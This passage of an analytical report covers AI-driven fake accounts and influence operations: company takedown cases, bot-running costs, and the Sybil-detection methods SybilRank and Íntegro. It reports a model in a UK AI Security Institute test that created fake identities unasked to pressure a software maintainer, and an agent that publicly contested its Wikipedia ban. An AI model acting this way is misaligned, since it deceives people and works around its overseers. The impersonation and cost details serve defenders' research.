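The Israeli network in Meta's report poses the same problem. It had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and clusters of them used an AI company's API to mass-produce comments that fitted the posts above them. The comments were meant to make the network's main accounts look popular. Meta considers the network an influence-for-hire business with several clients, and found it while investigating suspected coordination in the region.

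IntelEye also had about a thousand working accounts that commented to boost engagement. However, Meta lists audiences in France, Britain, Australia, Iran, the United States and three African countries, but none in Israel, where IntelEye's agents were posting about Netanyahu. The network Meta describes may belong to the second Israeli firm, to IntelEye, or to neither. It is also unclear whether its accounts were agents. Meta's description would largely fit a script that picked the post and the timing and used a model only for the wording.

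### An agent in a real activist's name

The best-documented case of an agent in conversation comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes nine influence operations whose operators used Claude, the company's model, before Anthropic banned them. One operation served the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. Its operators had an agent clone a real activist's Telegram account. The agent read roughly 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and the operators told it, in Persian, that it was now that person. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that AI was involved.

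Bilge and colleagues showed in 2009 that people readily accept a request from a copy of somebody they already know. Their copies could do little once accepted, whereas this one could keep talking in the friend's manner about whatever the other person brought up. It also collected much more than the profile details that the 2011 socialbots gathered. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from the conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also used the false identity to send a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

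The agent's memory was a set of files that it loaded at each session. Over time, the operators added lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. Anthropic found that this let the agent keep producing content without a person directing every session. A committee still approved material, and correctors passed drafts up to managers. The memory may also help defenders, because every workspace followed the same playbook, and accounts that share a playbook are likely to resemble each other.

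It is not known how many conversations the agent held, whether any of its contacts became suspicious, or what people did as a result. Anthropic found the operation through its own investigation, apparently without a complaint from anyone it deceived.

Model developers can also observe these operations, in addition to platforms, outside researchers and users. A developer can read the instructions that operators give, often before the first post appears, but Anthropic notes that it loses sight of an operation once the content goes live. Developers can share what they see with platforms and with each other. Meta removed a Russian network after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shared its findings, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya. When an operator downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, as the Chinese models allow, the developer cannot see the instructions,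 refuse a request or ban an account. The public record therefore probably underrepresents operations that use such models.

### Where the model only writes, or only programs

In most of Anthropic's other cases, Claude did background work for the fake accounts. A Turkish technology company used it to build a platform that ran about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters, with dashboards that counted likes and views. Claude mainly wrote code in that case, and the accounts may have differed from scripted bots only in that a model wrote the script. A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for some 70 invented news sites, and more than 250 fake X accounts spread the links. An operation that Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates funded about 300 fake influencer accounts.

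OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes requests of this kind. One set of accounts used ChatGPT to invent Americans and Chinese immigrants who would encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. The accounts also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. That month, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) announced bans on two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China.

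Such a system may need to perceive very little. In Bangladesh, one man's program, named "fake_news_3.py", called Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 picture descriptions. A second script queued the finished videos on YouTube well in advance, and no part of the system read what viewers wrote. In Kenya, an operator asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time and told the model to make them sound like spontaneous comments. Both operations used prepared texts, as a scripted bot does, and the only difference is that a model wrote them.

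Operations of this sort still make old mistakes, and sometimes reuse text even though original text costs them almost nothing. On one day in September 2025, the French agency's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of its commenting accounts were created in the same two months. Meta describes a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that used language models to write unique articles for its websites, while one group of its accounts posted identical text in quick succession. The Russian network that OpenAI reported to Meta promoted a sham research body called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

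According to Meta, every covert influence network in its report used generative AI, if only for profile photographs, and the company found all of them through behaviour, technical traces and network analysis. Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works against operations that use AI. This is probably right for the operations it caught. But a network that escaped these methods would not be in the report, so the perfect record is partly a result of how the cases were selected.

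### Fraud, recruitment and an agent with a grievance

Influence campaigns get most of the attention, but scammers also use fake people. Meta acted against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams as well as four covert influence operations. Scripted bots could not produce the weeks of affectionate messages that a romance scam depends on, so criminals had to write them by hand.

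Anthropic also describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, trying to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur armed units there. Claude drafted the approaches in the local dialect, translated the replies, and checked the messages in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. A person chose the targets and directed the exchange, so this was an AI-assisted sockpuppet rather than an autonomous agent, though the recipients would have had trouble telling the difference. The operator worked for several days on the stage after acceptance, which the early trials hardly measured.

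How agents react to being blocked is less well documented. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that contributed to Wikipedia articles until volunteer editors banned it. The agent then published several blog posts in which it complained about the ban and defended its edits by saying they cited verifiable sources. The scripted bots that Xing blocked in the Ben-Gurion trials had no way to respond. An agent can look for another outlet after a ban, and a platform's appeals team may receive well-argued appeals from agents. One case can't show how common this is, or how much the agent's owner encouraged it.

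### Fake accounts that nobody ordered

In July 2026, a model being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created false identities without being asked to impersonate anyone. It used the fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes a project accepts.

Investigators usually assume that somebody wanted the fake accounts they find. In this case, tracing the accounts would have led to a public institute that had not asked for them. The accounts had a clear tactical use, since several apparent strangers who want a change are more persuasive than one. A single test can't establish how common this behaviour is, but it does show that an agent can start using Sybils on its own.

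### Scripted bots and agents compared

In the table, "field" marks behaviour seen in use on a real platform, "laboratory" marks behaviour seen only in a test, and "predicted" marks behaviour that researchers expect but have not documented. The field entries for scripted bots include the academic trials, because those ran on live networks. Some of the field entries for agents come from automated accounts that may have used a model only to write their text. One of these is the fox8 botnet on Twitter, which was detected because it posted a chatbot's refusals.

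| | Scripted bot | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Quotations, reposts and random sentences, with no grasp of what others wrote (field) | Live political conversations with a real activist's contacts (field) |
| Memory | A record of which phase it is in and whom to approach (field) | Files of instructions and doctrine that carry over between sessions (field); one invented life kept consistent for years (predicted) |
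| Reaction to being challenged | None; employees told Xing bots they were fake, and the bots had no answer (field) | Public complaints after a ban (field); calming a suspicious contact with a plausible story (predicted) |
| Variety of text | Copied or generated from simple word statistics (field) | New comments fitted to each post (field) |
| Autonomy | Fixed commands from a central program (field) | Opening accounts and coordinating messages (field); making fake accounts that no operator requested (laboratory); swarms that adapt for long periods with little supervision (predicted) |
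| Typical errors | Repeated text, nonsense, and claims that a staff directory disproves (field) | A model's refusals posted by mistake, and near-identical material published within minutes (field) |

The entry on challenges is the weakest because the companies describe what operators asked for in the operations above but say little about how the conversations went. Defenders therefore can't learn from these cases how an agent responds when a stranger asks it an awkward question, or whether it gives itself away. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told The New York Times that agents "have an ability to blend in and look more like a human user". That is plausible, and the case of the cloned activist supports it, but nobody has measured it on a large platform by comparing agents with scripted bots of the same age and appearance.

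### Do the campaigns change anyone's mind?

Renée DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but stresses that whether such campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. Companies' published figures give her doubts considerable support.

Anthropic rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to a single community on a single platform, to 6. It published ratings for eight of its nine cases: one 1, three 2s, three 3s and one 4. The 3s meant mainly that the material had appeared on several platforms. The 4 went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily on an FM radio station. Its reach came from the radio broadcasts and had little to do with fake accounts. Anthropic writes that most of the content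 it found drew little or no authentic engagement. The Malaysian platform recorded millions of views for one official's account, but those numbers came from the operator's own dashboard, and the platform existed partly to manufacture views.

In Meta's cases, the networks that used AI more elaborately did not attract more followers. The Burke Institute's operators gave their invented analysts matching photographs, biographies and videos of them speaking to the camera. After about $6,400 of advertising, about 200 accounts followed the network's Facebook pages and another 200 followed its Instagram accounts. The Iranian meme pages, which used AI only for some of their content, averaged at least 2,500 followers per Instagram account. The Israeli network averaged at least 230, but the comparison is unfair to it because many of its accounts existed only to comment. The followers in all three cases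 may be fake.

Even the Iranian network had modest results. *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), published by the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement, quotes a Meta spokesperson who told the news site Axios that engagement was "meaningful but limited" and that none of the approaches to politicians and news organisations succeeded.

Researchers disagree about what operators gain from AI. *Cheap Tricks*, a study by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) for the analysis firm Graphika, finds that AI has made production faster and larger in scale, without the added sophistication that experts had expected. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* comes close to the opposite conclusion. The company tracked Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X and found that their posts fell by half between 2024 and 2026, while the number of active accounts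 stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. It infers that the operators are probably using AI to improve their content, and that they have not widely adopted agents to create accounts.

The two findings can both be true, since Graphika looked at campaigns that visibly relied on AI and Two Six counted everything it could attribute to two countries on one platform. But Two Six could count only the accounts that somebody recognised as inauthentic, and this weakness grows as agents improve. If the better accounts now escape notice, the count would stay flat or fall while the real number rose. Two Six's figures are good evidence against large numbers of crude agent accounts on X, but much weaker evidence about careful ones.

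The low engagement figures partly reflect Anthropic's interruption of several operations before they had time to build an audience. Reach is also a poor measure of persuasion, whether it is high or low. A million people can scroll past a post without changing their views. To find out whether a campaign changed views, a researcher would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, and none of these company reports attempts that. The closest thing to such a test was an experiment in which researchers secretly posted AI-written arguments on Reddit, but it measured replies in a forum whose members had come to have their views challenged.

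Public opinion is only one possible target. The false activist scored a two on the Breakout Scale, yet his contacts were in a country that imprisons dissidents, and the operators were sorting others there by their arrest history. An operator who wants one employee to open a file, or one source to send a report, does not need an audience. The cases of 2026 give a security team little reason so far to fear mass persuasion by agents, and more reason to worry about private messages from somebody its staff think they know.

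## What it costs to run fake accounts

An operator pays to open accounts, to keep the platform from blocking them, to produce text, and to have people supervise the work. With *N* accounts in use, the daily cost is roughly

*N* × (*a*/*L* + *k* + *m* × *t*) + *W*

Here *a* is the price of opening an account and *L* is the number of days it survives, so *a*/*L* is the daily cost of replacing blocked accounts. Disguising an account's network address and device costs *k* a day. Each account writes *m* messages a day at a cost of *t* each, and *W* is the daily wage bill. Language models have reduced *t*. A platform can't control *t*, but it can raise *a* by making registration harder and shorten *L* by blocking accounts sooner.

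### Prices in 2011

The first socialbots were cheap to set up. The main obstacle on Facebook was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Boshmaf and colleagues reported that companies employing people to solve CAPTCHAs charged about $1 per 1,000 and succeeded up to 98% of the time, so a CAPTCHA added about a tenth of a cent to the cost of an account. Email addresses and the copied text were free, and one central program did most of the supervision. Ready-made socialbots sold for as much as $29 each on the black market, so 102 of them would have cost about $2,960 at that price.

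Whether the bots made a profit depended on what the operator could sell. In the Facebook trial, each bot collected an average of 175 pieces of non-public data a day, or about 9,800 over eight weeks. A $29 bot would have recovered its price if each piece sold for about 0.3 cents. This estimate leaves out the operator's time, the blocked accounts and the difficulty of finding buyers. In *Design and analysis of a social botnet*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2013) concluded that at the underground prices of the time, mass infiltration might be profitable but was "not particularly attractive as a sustainable and independent business".

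The 2013 analysis is only partly reassuring, because it covers a business whose only income comes from infiltration. A government spreading propaganda doesn't need its accounts to earn anything, and a romance scammer earns money from the conversation after a target accepts a friend request. Language models can increase the scammer's income as well as reduce costs, which the 2013 analysis could not have included.

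### The price of a phone number

Most platforms now text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and sellers offer access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The prices come from some of the largest sellers.

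The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price of verifying a fake account over the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The university attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also vary by platform, from an average of $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. The country figures average over platforms and the platform figures average over countries, so neither set shows the price of verifying a Facebook account in Japan, for example.

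These prices cover passing one check, and a finished account needs more than that. The $29 price from 2011 was for a whole socialbot, so comparing it with these prices doesn't show how much cheaper fake accounts have become. A solved CAPTCHA is a fairer comparison because it is also a single check. Even the $0.08 verification costs about 80 times as much as a solved CAPTCHA did, and the Japanese one costs nearly 5,000 times as much.

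The list price can also understate what an operator pays. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90% with another. If buyers pay for failed attempts too, a $0.26 verification costs $1.24 per success with the first seller and at most $0.29 with the second. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. A platform can therefore raise the effective price about fourfold even if sellers charge the same.

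Expensive phone numbers protect a country only on some platforms. The researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. An operator can register a Facebook account with a cheap foreign number and still post about a Japanese election, so Japan's price of $4.93 offers little protection on Facebook.

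Laws can remove part of the supply. After Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, but sellers based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, banks of SIM cards used to receive verification codes. The index should eventually show whether the law raises British prices.

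### Ten thousand messages a day

AI developers charge for text by the token, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 accounts and each writes ten messages a day. For each message, the model reads 2,000 tokens (the persona, some notes and the conversation so far) and writes 100. Together, the accounts read 20 million tokens a day and write 1 million.

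DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a reasonable model to price this with, because anyone can download it and it is recent. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat's report on the model's launch, gives the developer's off-peak rates as $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. The daily bill is then

20 × $0.15 + 1 × $0.60 = $3.60,

or about a third of a cent per account. At peak hours it doubles to $7.20.

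Other prices don't change the conclusion much. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, V4.1-Flash cost $0.03 and $0.20 on 24 November and $0.15 and $0.60 two days later, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). At the lower rates, the work would cost $0.80 a day. Closed models, which only their developers control, can also be cheap. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna to $0.20 and $1.20, at which the same work would cost $5.20 a day. On GPT-6.1 Sol, listed at $2 and $10 in Inferse's *Models* (2026), it would cost $50 a day.

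People cost far more than the model. If a person needs two minutes to read a conversation and answer it, 10,000 messages take 333 hours, which is a full day's work for about 42 people. That would cost $667 a day at an assumed wage of $2 an hour, or $5,000 at $15 an hour. The exact wage hardly matters, since people would have to work for about one cent an hour to match the model's cost.

The *Methodology* for the Cambridge index, COTSI, cites a NATO research centre's finding that €10 buys about 200 fake comments, so 10,000 would cost €500. COTSI uses the figure to illustrate how automated the industry is, and the price includes the accounts that post the comments and the seller's profit, so it can't be read as a wage for writing comments.

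*SoK* (2023), a study of online identity checks, cites a US Senate report that put the budget of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, at about $1.25 million a month. The model bill in the example is $108 a month. The two can't be compared directly, because the agency's money paid for much more than typing and nobody has matched it to a number of messages. But an organisation with even a small fraction of that budget could easily afford to generate text.

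The next table compares the Cambridge verification prices with the cost of writing text for the thousand accounts, which is $3.60 a day. The last column shows how many days of writing would cost as much as verifying all the accounts once.

| Verification | Average price | For 1,000 accounts | Days of text for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 | $80 | 22 |
| X or Instagram | $0.10 | $100 | 28 |
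| TikTok or LinkedIn | $0.11 | $110 | 31 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 | $260 | 72 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $890 | 247 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $1,020 | 283 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | $4,930 | 1,369 |

If an account verified at the American price survives for less than 72 days, its phone check costs more than generating all its text. Accounts that never work raise the operator's cost per working account. IntelEye, for example, bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked. If each had cost $0.10, the firm would have paid $1 per working account, the cost of generating 278 days of text.

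Checking messages can also cost more than writing them. Someone who spends five seconds on each of the 10,000 messages needs almost 14 hours a day, which costs $28 at the low wage and $208 at the high one. Operators can skip the check, and many probably do, but they risk posting a chatbot's refusal or contradicting the client's position. The operation that cloned an Iranian activist still had a committee approve its material, so operators who care what their accounts post may keep paying people to check it.

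### When the agent browses and plans

The agent in the example reads one conversation and replies. An agent that looks through a feed, opens several profiles and decides whom to approach reads much more, and may read the same text repeatedly. The surrounding program sends the model the growing record of the session at every step, so the number of tokens rises faster than the number of pages visited.

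Developers charge much less for this repeated text. When a request begins with text that the model has recently processed, the developer can reuse the stored result, which is called caching. V4.1-Flash costs $0.003 per million cached tokens off-peak, a fiftieth of the normal rate. The table shows the daily cost of the same 10,000 messages with heavier token use. The token counts in its second and third rows are assumptions, since none of the exposed operations has published figures.

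| Tokens read and written per message | V4.1-Flash, nothing cached | V4.1-Flash, 90% of reading cached | GPT-6.1 Sol, nothing cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 100 (replies only) | $3.60 | $0.95 | $50 |
| 50,000 and 2,000 (browses first) | $87 | $21 | $1,200 |
| 500,000 and 10,000 (browses and plans at length) | $810 | $149 | $11,000 |

In the last row, an agent can cost more than people. Without caching, the open model costs more than 42 people paid $2 an hour, and GPT-6.1 Sol costs more than twice as much as 42 people paid $15 an hour. But a person who browsed as thoroughly as the agent does in this row would need more than two minutes per message, so the comparison somewhat overstates the agent's relative cost.

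At $810 a day, each account uses $0.81 of model time, and American phone verification costs only as much as about eight hours of it. The model is therefore the larger expense for agents that browse the platform as a curious person would, while accounts remain the larger expense for agents that mostly reply. An operator with a limited budget has a reason to let only a few accounts browse widely and have the rest read very little. If operators do this, many agents will post and reply while reading almost nothing, which a platform could see in its logs, though nobody has reported checking for it.

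### The costs a platform can raise

Platforms can't make language models expensive for the people who operate fake accounts. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 companies selling access to that one model in October, so an operator refused by one could go to another. Platforms have more influence over the other things operators buy. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a survey by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, traced how a seller of counterfeit handbags on Twitter depended on specialists who registered accounts in bulk. Those specialists depended on people who solved CAPTCHAs, on SIM farms, and on rented network addresses that got around blocks. The survey argues that these dependencies are fragile, and that defenders should disrupt the shared suppliers as well as protect each user. That argument is still sound because LLM agents need the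 same accounts and addresses.

Stricter identity rules would raise the price of opening an account. In *SoK*'s cost model, each person may hold two accounts per platform, one personal and one for business, so a thousand accounts require at least 500 identities, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of accounts. The model leaves out breaches that would give an attacker identity data for free, and according to *SoK*, one weak point in the system could make the cost collapse. Stricter rules would also burden real users, particularly people without valid identity documents.

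Early blocking makes every account less useful, however the operator obtained it. About a fifth of strangers accepted a request in the early trials. At that rate, an operator gains about ten contacts if the platform blocks the account after 50 requests, but only about two if it blocks the account after ten. For an account verified at the American price, that raises the cost of each contact from 2.6 cents to 13 cents.

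Thirteen cents will deter a spammer who earns a few cents per victim, but not a government. The Internet Research Agency's monthly budget would have paid for about 4.8 million American verifications. Well-funded operators are probably limited more by time than by money. *Economic feasibility study for stealthy socialbot network establishment* compared the estimated cost of building a network of socialbots automatically with the price of buying fake accounts. In its two case studies, an operator could afford to build a fully stealthy network, but infiltration took unacceptably long. To finish in an acceptable time at the same scale, the operator had to make the bots less stealthy.

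Conversation that costs little to generate doesn't remove that limit, since an operator in a hurry still has to send many requests, and many will fail. But the study's result is about operating at scale, and someone who wants to reach ten employees of one firm can wait for months.

### Own hardware and aged accounts

Some operators avoid token charges by running a downloaded model on their own machines, but they then pay for hardware and electricity. In the basic example this saves at most $3.60 a day, and a server able to run V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, would almost certainly cost more than that. An operator with such a light load gains secrecy but probably saves no money. Running the model locally does save money for agents that browse heavily, whose uncached token bill reaches nearly $300,000 a year. Either way, the operator still needs accounts and phone numbers, which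 make up a larger share of the total when computing is cheaper.

Aged accounts are a more serious problem for a defence based on registration checks, which do little against them because somebody else passed the checks long ago, perhaps when they were weaker. The accounts also come with a history. Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software, found that fake accounts start at about $0.08 and that the price rises with age, number of friends or followers, country and platform. Buyers pay more to avoid waiting for an account to age, so they lose more when the platform blocks it, which makes early blocking more valuable. If a good aged account cost $29, as the most expensive socialbots did in 2011, and survived for a month, it would cost about 97 cents a day, about 270 times as much as the text it posted.

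States may not need to use the market for fake accounts. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, said that state-level actors often rely on their own infrastructure, although he suspects that they still outsource some work to smaller sellers. Thomas and colleagues similarly warned that research on underground markets misses criminals who avoid the forums or do everything themselves. A government that can get phone numbers from its own carriers pays almost nothing for verification, so a rise in the Cambridge index would not affect it. It can still lose accounts, however, and rebuilding their contacts and history takes time.

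## Detecting fakes by their requests and connections

The designers of early defences against fake accounts assumed that few real people would befriend a fake. Anyone can open a thousand accounts and connect them to one another, but a connection between a fake account and a real one, called an attack edge, exists only if a real person agrees to it. If attack edges are rare, they form a bottleneck between the fakes and the rest of the network, and a platform can search for it without reading anything the accounts write.

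### The assumption that fakes have few real friends

The idea comes from peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share files or storage directly, without a company in the middle. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006), in *SybilGuard*, observed that malicious users "can create many identities but few trust relationships". In their system, a participant checks another account by following a random path through the friendship network from each side, and accepts the account if the two paths cross. Paths that enter through the same friendship between a fake and an honest user merge, which limits how many fakes that friendship can let in. In a simulated network of a million people, each such friendship let in nearly 2,000 fakes. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced that to about ten. An attacker would then need nearly 100,000 friendships with honest users before the fakes outnumbered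 them, compared with 500 under SybilGuard.

These figures depend on what counts as a friendship. In SybilGuard, a friendship joins two people, such as colleagues or relatives, who trust each other not to launch an attack. Yu and colleagues warned that this is quite different from a friendship in an online chat room, but many Facebook friendships are closer to the chat-room kind. Even so, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Stein, Chen and Mangla, the Facebook engineers quoted earlier, assumed that fakes have few real friends when they judged fake accounts much less valuable to attackers than hijacked ones.

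The socialbots of 2011 broke that assumption, with roughly 30 attack edges each and about 3,000 in all. At ten fakes per attack edge, SybilLimit would have allowed about 30,000 fakes, 300 times as many as the team ran, so its guarantee would have been useless against them. Boshmaf and colleagues called the assumption "not safe" and said the same of every system that makes it about an online social network. Operators could also buy connections. By 2015, underground sellers would connect a fake account with 1,000 users for $26 or less.

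SybilGuard and SybilLimit also need the real part of the network to be "fast mixing", meaning a short random walk from any account can end up almost anywhere. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough on the social sites Friendster and LiveJournal and in DBLP, a database of computer scientists who have written papers together. However, Yang and colleagues cite later measurements in which networks based on strong trust, including DBLP, did not mix fast. The two requirements may therefore conflict, because people who befriend others freely make a network mix quickly but also make it easy to infiltrate.

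### SybilRank, step by step

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), kept the assumption but designed their system, SybilRank, only for cheap accounts made in bulk, which they thought could not win many real friends. SybilRank only ranks accounts by suspicion, and staff decide which are fake, because automatic verdicts flag too many real people.

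Staff first check a few accounts by hand, and SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In every round, each account gives away all its trust in equal shares to its connections and receives shares from them in return. If deg(*u*) is the number of connections that account *u* has, the trust of account *v* after round *i* is

*T*ᵢ(*v*) = Σ *T*ᵢ₋₁(*u*) / deg(*u*),

where the sum runs over all accounts *u* connected to *v*.

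The process stops after about log *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of accounts. By then, trust has spread fairly evenly among the real accounts, but little has crossed the attack edges. If the rounds continued, each account's trust would become proportional to its number of connections, whether it was real or fake. After the last round, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of connections, so that a fake with many friends doesn't outrank a real person with few. It ranks the accounts with the lowest scores as the most suspicious.

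In a small example, four real accounts, A to D, are all connected to one another, and so are three fakes, X to Z. D has accepted a request from X, which creates one attack edge. Staff have checked A and give it 108 units of trust, chosen to keep the fractions simple. SybilRank runs for three rounds because the base-2 logarithm of 7, the number of accounts, is about 2.8.

| One attack edge | A | B | C | D | X | Y | Z |
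|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Start | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 33 | 21 | 21 | 24 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 28 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Score (trust ÷ connections) | 6.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In round 2, for example, D has 36 units and four connections, so X receives 9. After round 3, the lowest score among the real accounts is more than three times the highest score among the fakes.

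Now suppose that D, who accepts strangers easily, has also accepted Y and Z.

| Three attack edges | A | B | C | D | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Start | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Round 3 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Score (trust ÷ connections) | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

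The fakes still rank below all the real people, but they now hold 24 units instead of 12, and D, the lowest-ranked real person, has a score less than twice theirs. In a large network with many people like D, staff working up from the bottom of the list would start to find the bots' victims mixed in with the bots.

Cao and colleagues proved that with *g* attack edges, the number of fakes that rank above real accounts is at most on the order of *g* log *n*. The proof assumes that the attack edges fall on real users at random and that the real part of the network mixes fast. Like the limits in SybilGuard and SybilLimit, this limit grows each time a real user accepts a fake's request.

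### The first trial at Tuenti

Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, employed 14 people full-time to review accounts that users reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on an August 2011 snapshot of the entire network, with 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. A clustering program divided the network into 595 communities, and staff checked four accounts in each to find ones they could trust. Without a trusted account nearby, real people in a remote community would have received little trust and looked fake.

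All of the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. Staff then inspected 100 randomly chosen accounts from each group of 50,000, moving up the list. Nearly all were fake in the lowest 50,000, and about 90% in the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. The team estimated that staff could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours by reviewing the lowest 200,000 accounts, while finding as many through user reports would take 10,300 hours.

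The 90% figure is fairly solid, because it comes from about 400 inspected accounts and chance could shift it by only about three percentage points. It is much less clear how many fakes SybilRank missed, because Tuenti kept the team's estimate confidential. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that fakes with many real friends can rank high, and say this is true of every defence based on the friendship network. Before ranking the accounts, they left out very new ones and removed some friendships from those with extremely many. Several of these highly connected accounts were carefully maintained fakes. So the trial is good evidence that SybilRank finds bulk spam accounts, but not that it would have found the socialbots of 2011.

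### Íntegro starts from the people who accept

Boshmaf, who led the socialbot trial, later worked with Logothetis and other colleagues on a defense against such attacks, *Íntegro* (2015). It was designed to predict where attack edges are, without assuming that they are rare. Some people are much more likely than others to accept a fake. The operator can change the fakes but has no control over these people's accounts, so a detector that learns to recognize likely victims is harder to mislead than one that learns to recognize fakes.

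Íntegro first trains a classifier to distinguish victims, the real users who accepted requests from known fakes, from users who received such requests but didn't accept. It uses details that platforms have readily available, such as how many friends and photos a person has and how long they have been a member. The predictions were mediocre. Given one random victim and one random non-victim, the classifier gave the victim the higher score 70% of the time on Facebook data and 76% on Tuenti data, compared with 50% for guessing.

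These predictions then reduce the weight of some connections. If *p*(*u*) is the estimated probability that account *u* is a victim, a connection between *u* and *v* has the weight

*w*(*u*, *v*) = min{1, 2 × (1 − max{*p*(*u*), *p*(*v*)})}.

A connection has a weight of 1 unless either of its two accounts is more likely than not to be a victim. At a probability of 95%, the weight drops to 0.1. The rest works as in SybilRank, except that each account divides its trust in proportion to the weights, and the sum of its connections' weights replaces the number of connections.

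Suppose that in the example with three attack edges, the classifier gives D a probability of 95% and everyone else 5%. Each of D's six connections then has a weight of 0.1. When an account's weights add up to less than 1, Íntegro lets it keep the remaining share of its trust in each round, which for D is 40%. After three rounds, the fakes hold 3.6 units of trust between them, compared with 24 under SybilRank. The fakes score 0.6, D scores 7.6, A scores 11.7, and B and C score 17.2.

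Íntegro guarantees that at most on the order of vol × log *n* fakes rank as high as real accounts, where vol is the sum of the weights on the attack edges. In the example, the weights tighten this guarantee by reducing vol from 3 to 0.3. If the classifier were uninformative and gave everybody a probability of 50%, all weights would be 1 and Íntegro would match SybilRank. The proof again assumes that attack edges fall at random, which was not true of the Facebook bots once they began to approach friends of friends.

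Boshmaf and colleagues therefore replayed part of that infiltration, adding 748 attack edges one by one in their original order. The probability that a random real account ranked above a random fake stayed over 92% with Íntegro but fell to around 70% with SybilRank. The test was easier for both systems because the 65 bots in the sample were all friends with one another, forming a dense cluster with 2,080 friendships.

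### The second trial at Tuenti

In February 2014, the team ran both systems on the accounts that had been active at Tuenti that day, several million in all. Staff inspected 100 accounts from each group of 20,000. In the lowest-ranked group, 95% of Íntegro's sample was fake, against 43% of SybilRank's. The 95% confidence intervals are about 89% to 98% and 34% to 53%, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Tuenti's user reports were still right only 5% of the time.

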